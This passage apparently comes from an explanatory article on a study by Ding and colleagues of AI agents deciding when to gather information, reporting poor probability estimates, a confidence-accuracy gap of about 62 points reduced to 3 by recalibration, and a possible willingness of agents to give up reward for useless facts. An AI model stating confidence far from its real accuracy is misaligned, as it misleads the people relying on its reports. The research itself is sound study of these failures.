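In more realistic tasks that did not state the probabilities, Ding and colleagues found that agents failed to act optimally, even after training that penalized gathering information. On one set of factual questions, a model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, and recalibration reduced the gap to 3. This supports the explanation that the agents failed because they estimated probabilities poorly. But every box in the first task might contain the prize, so the experiment did not offer agents useless information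 like the ledger. An agent could therefore follow the rule in that task and still be willing to give up reward for useless facts.
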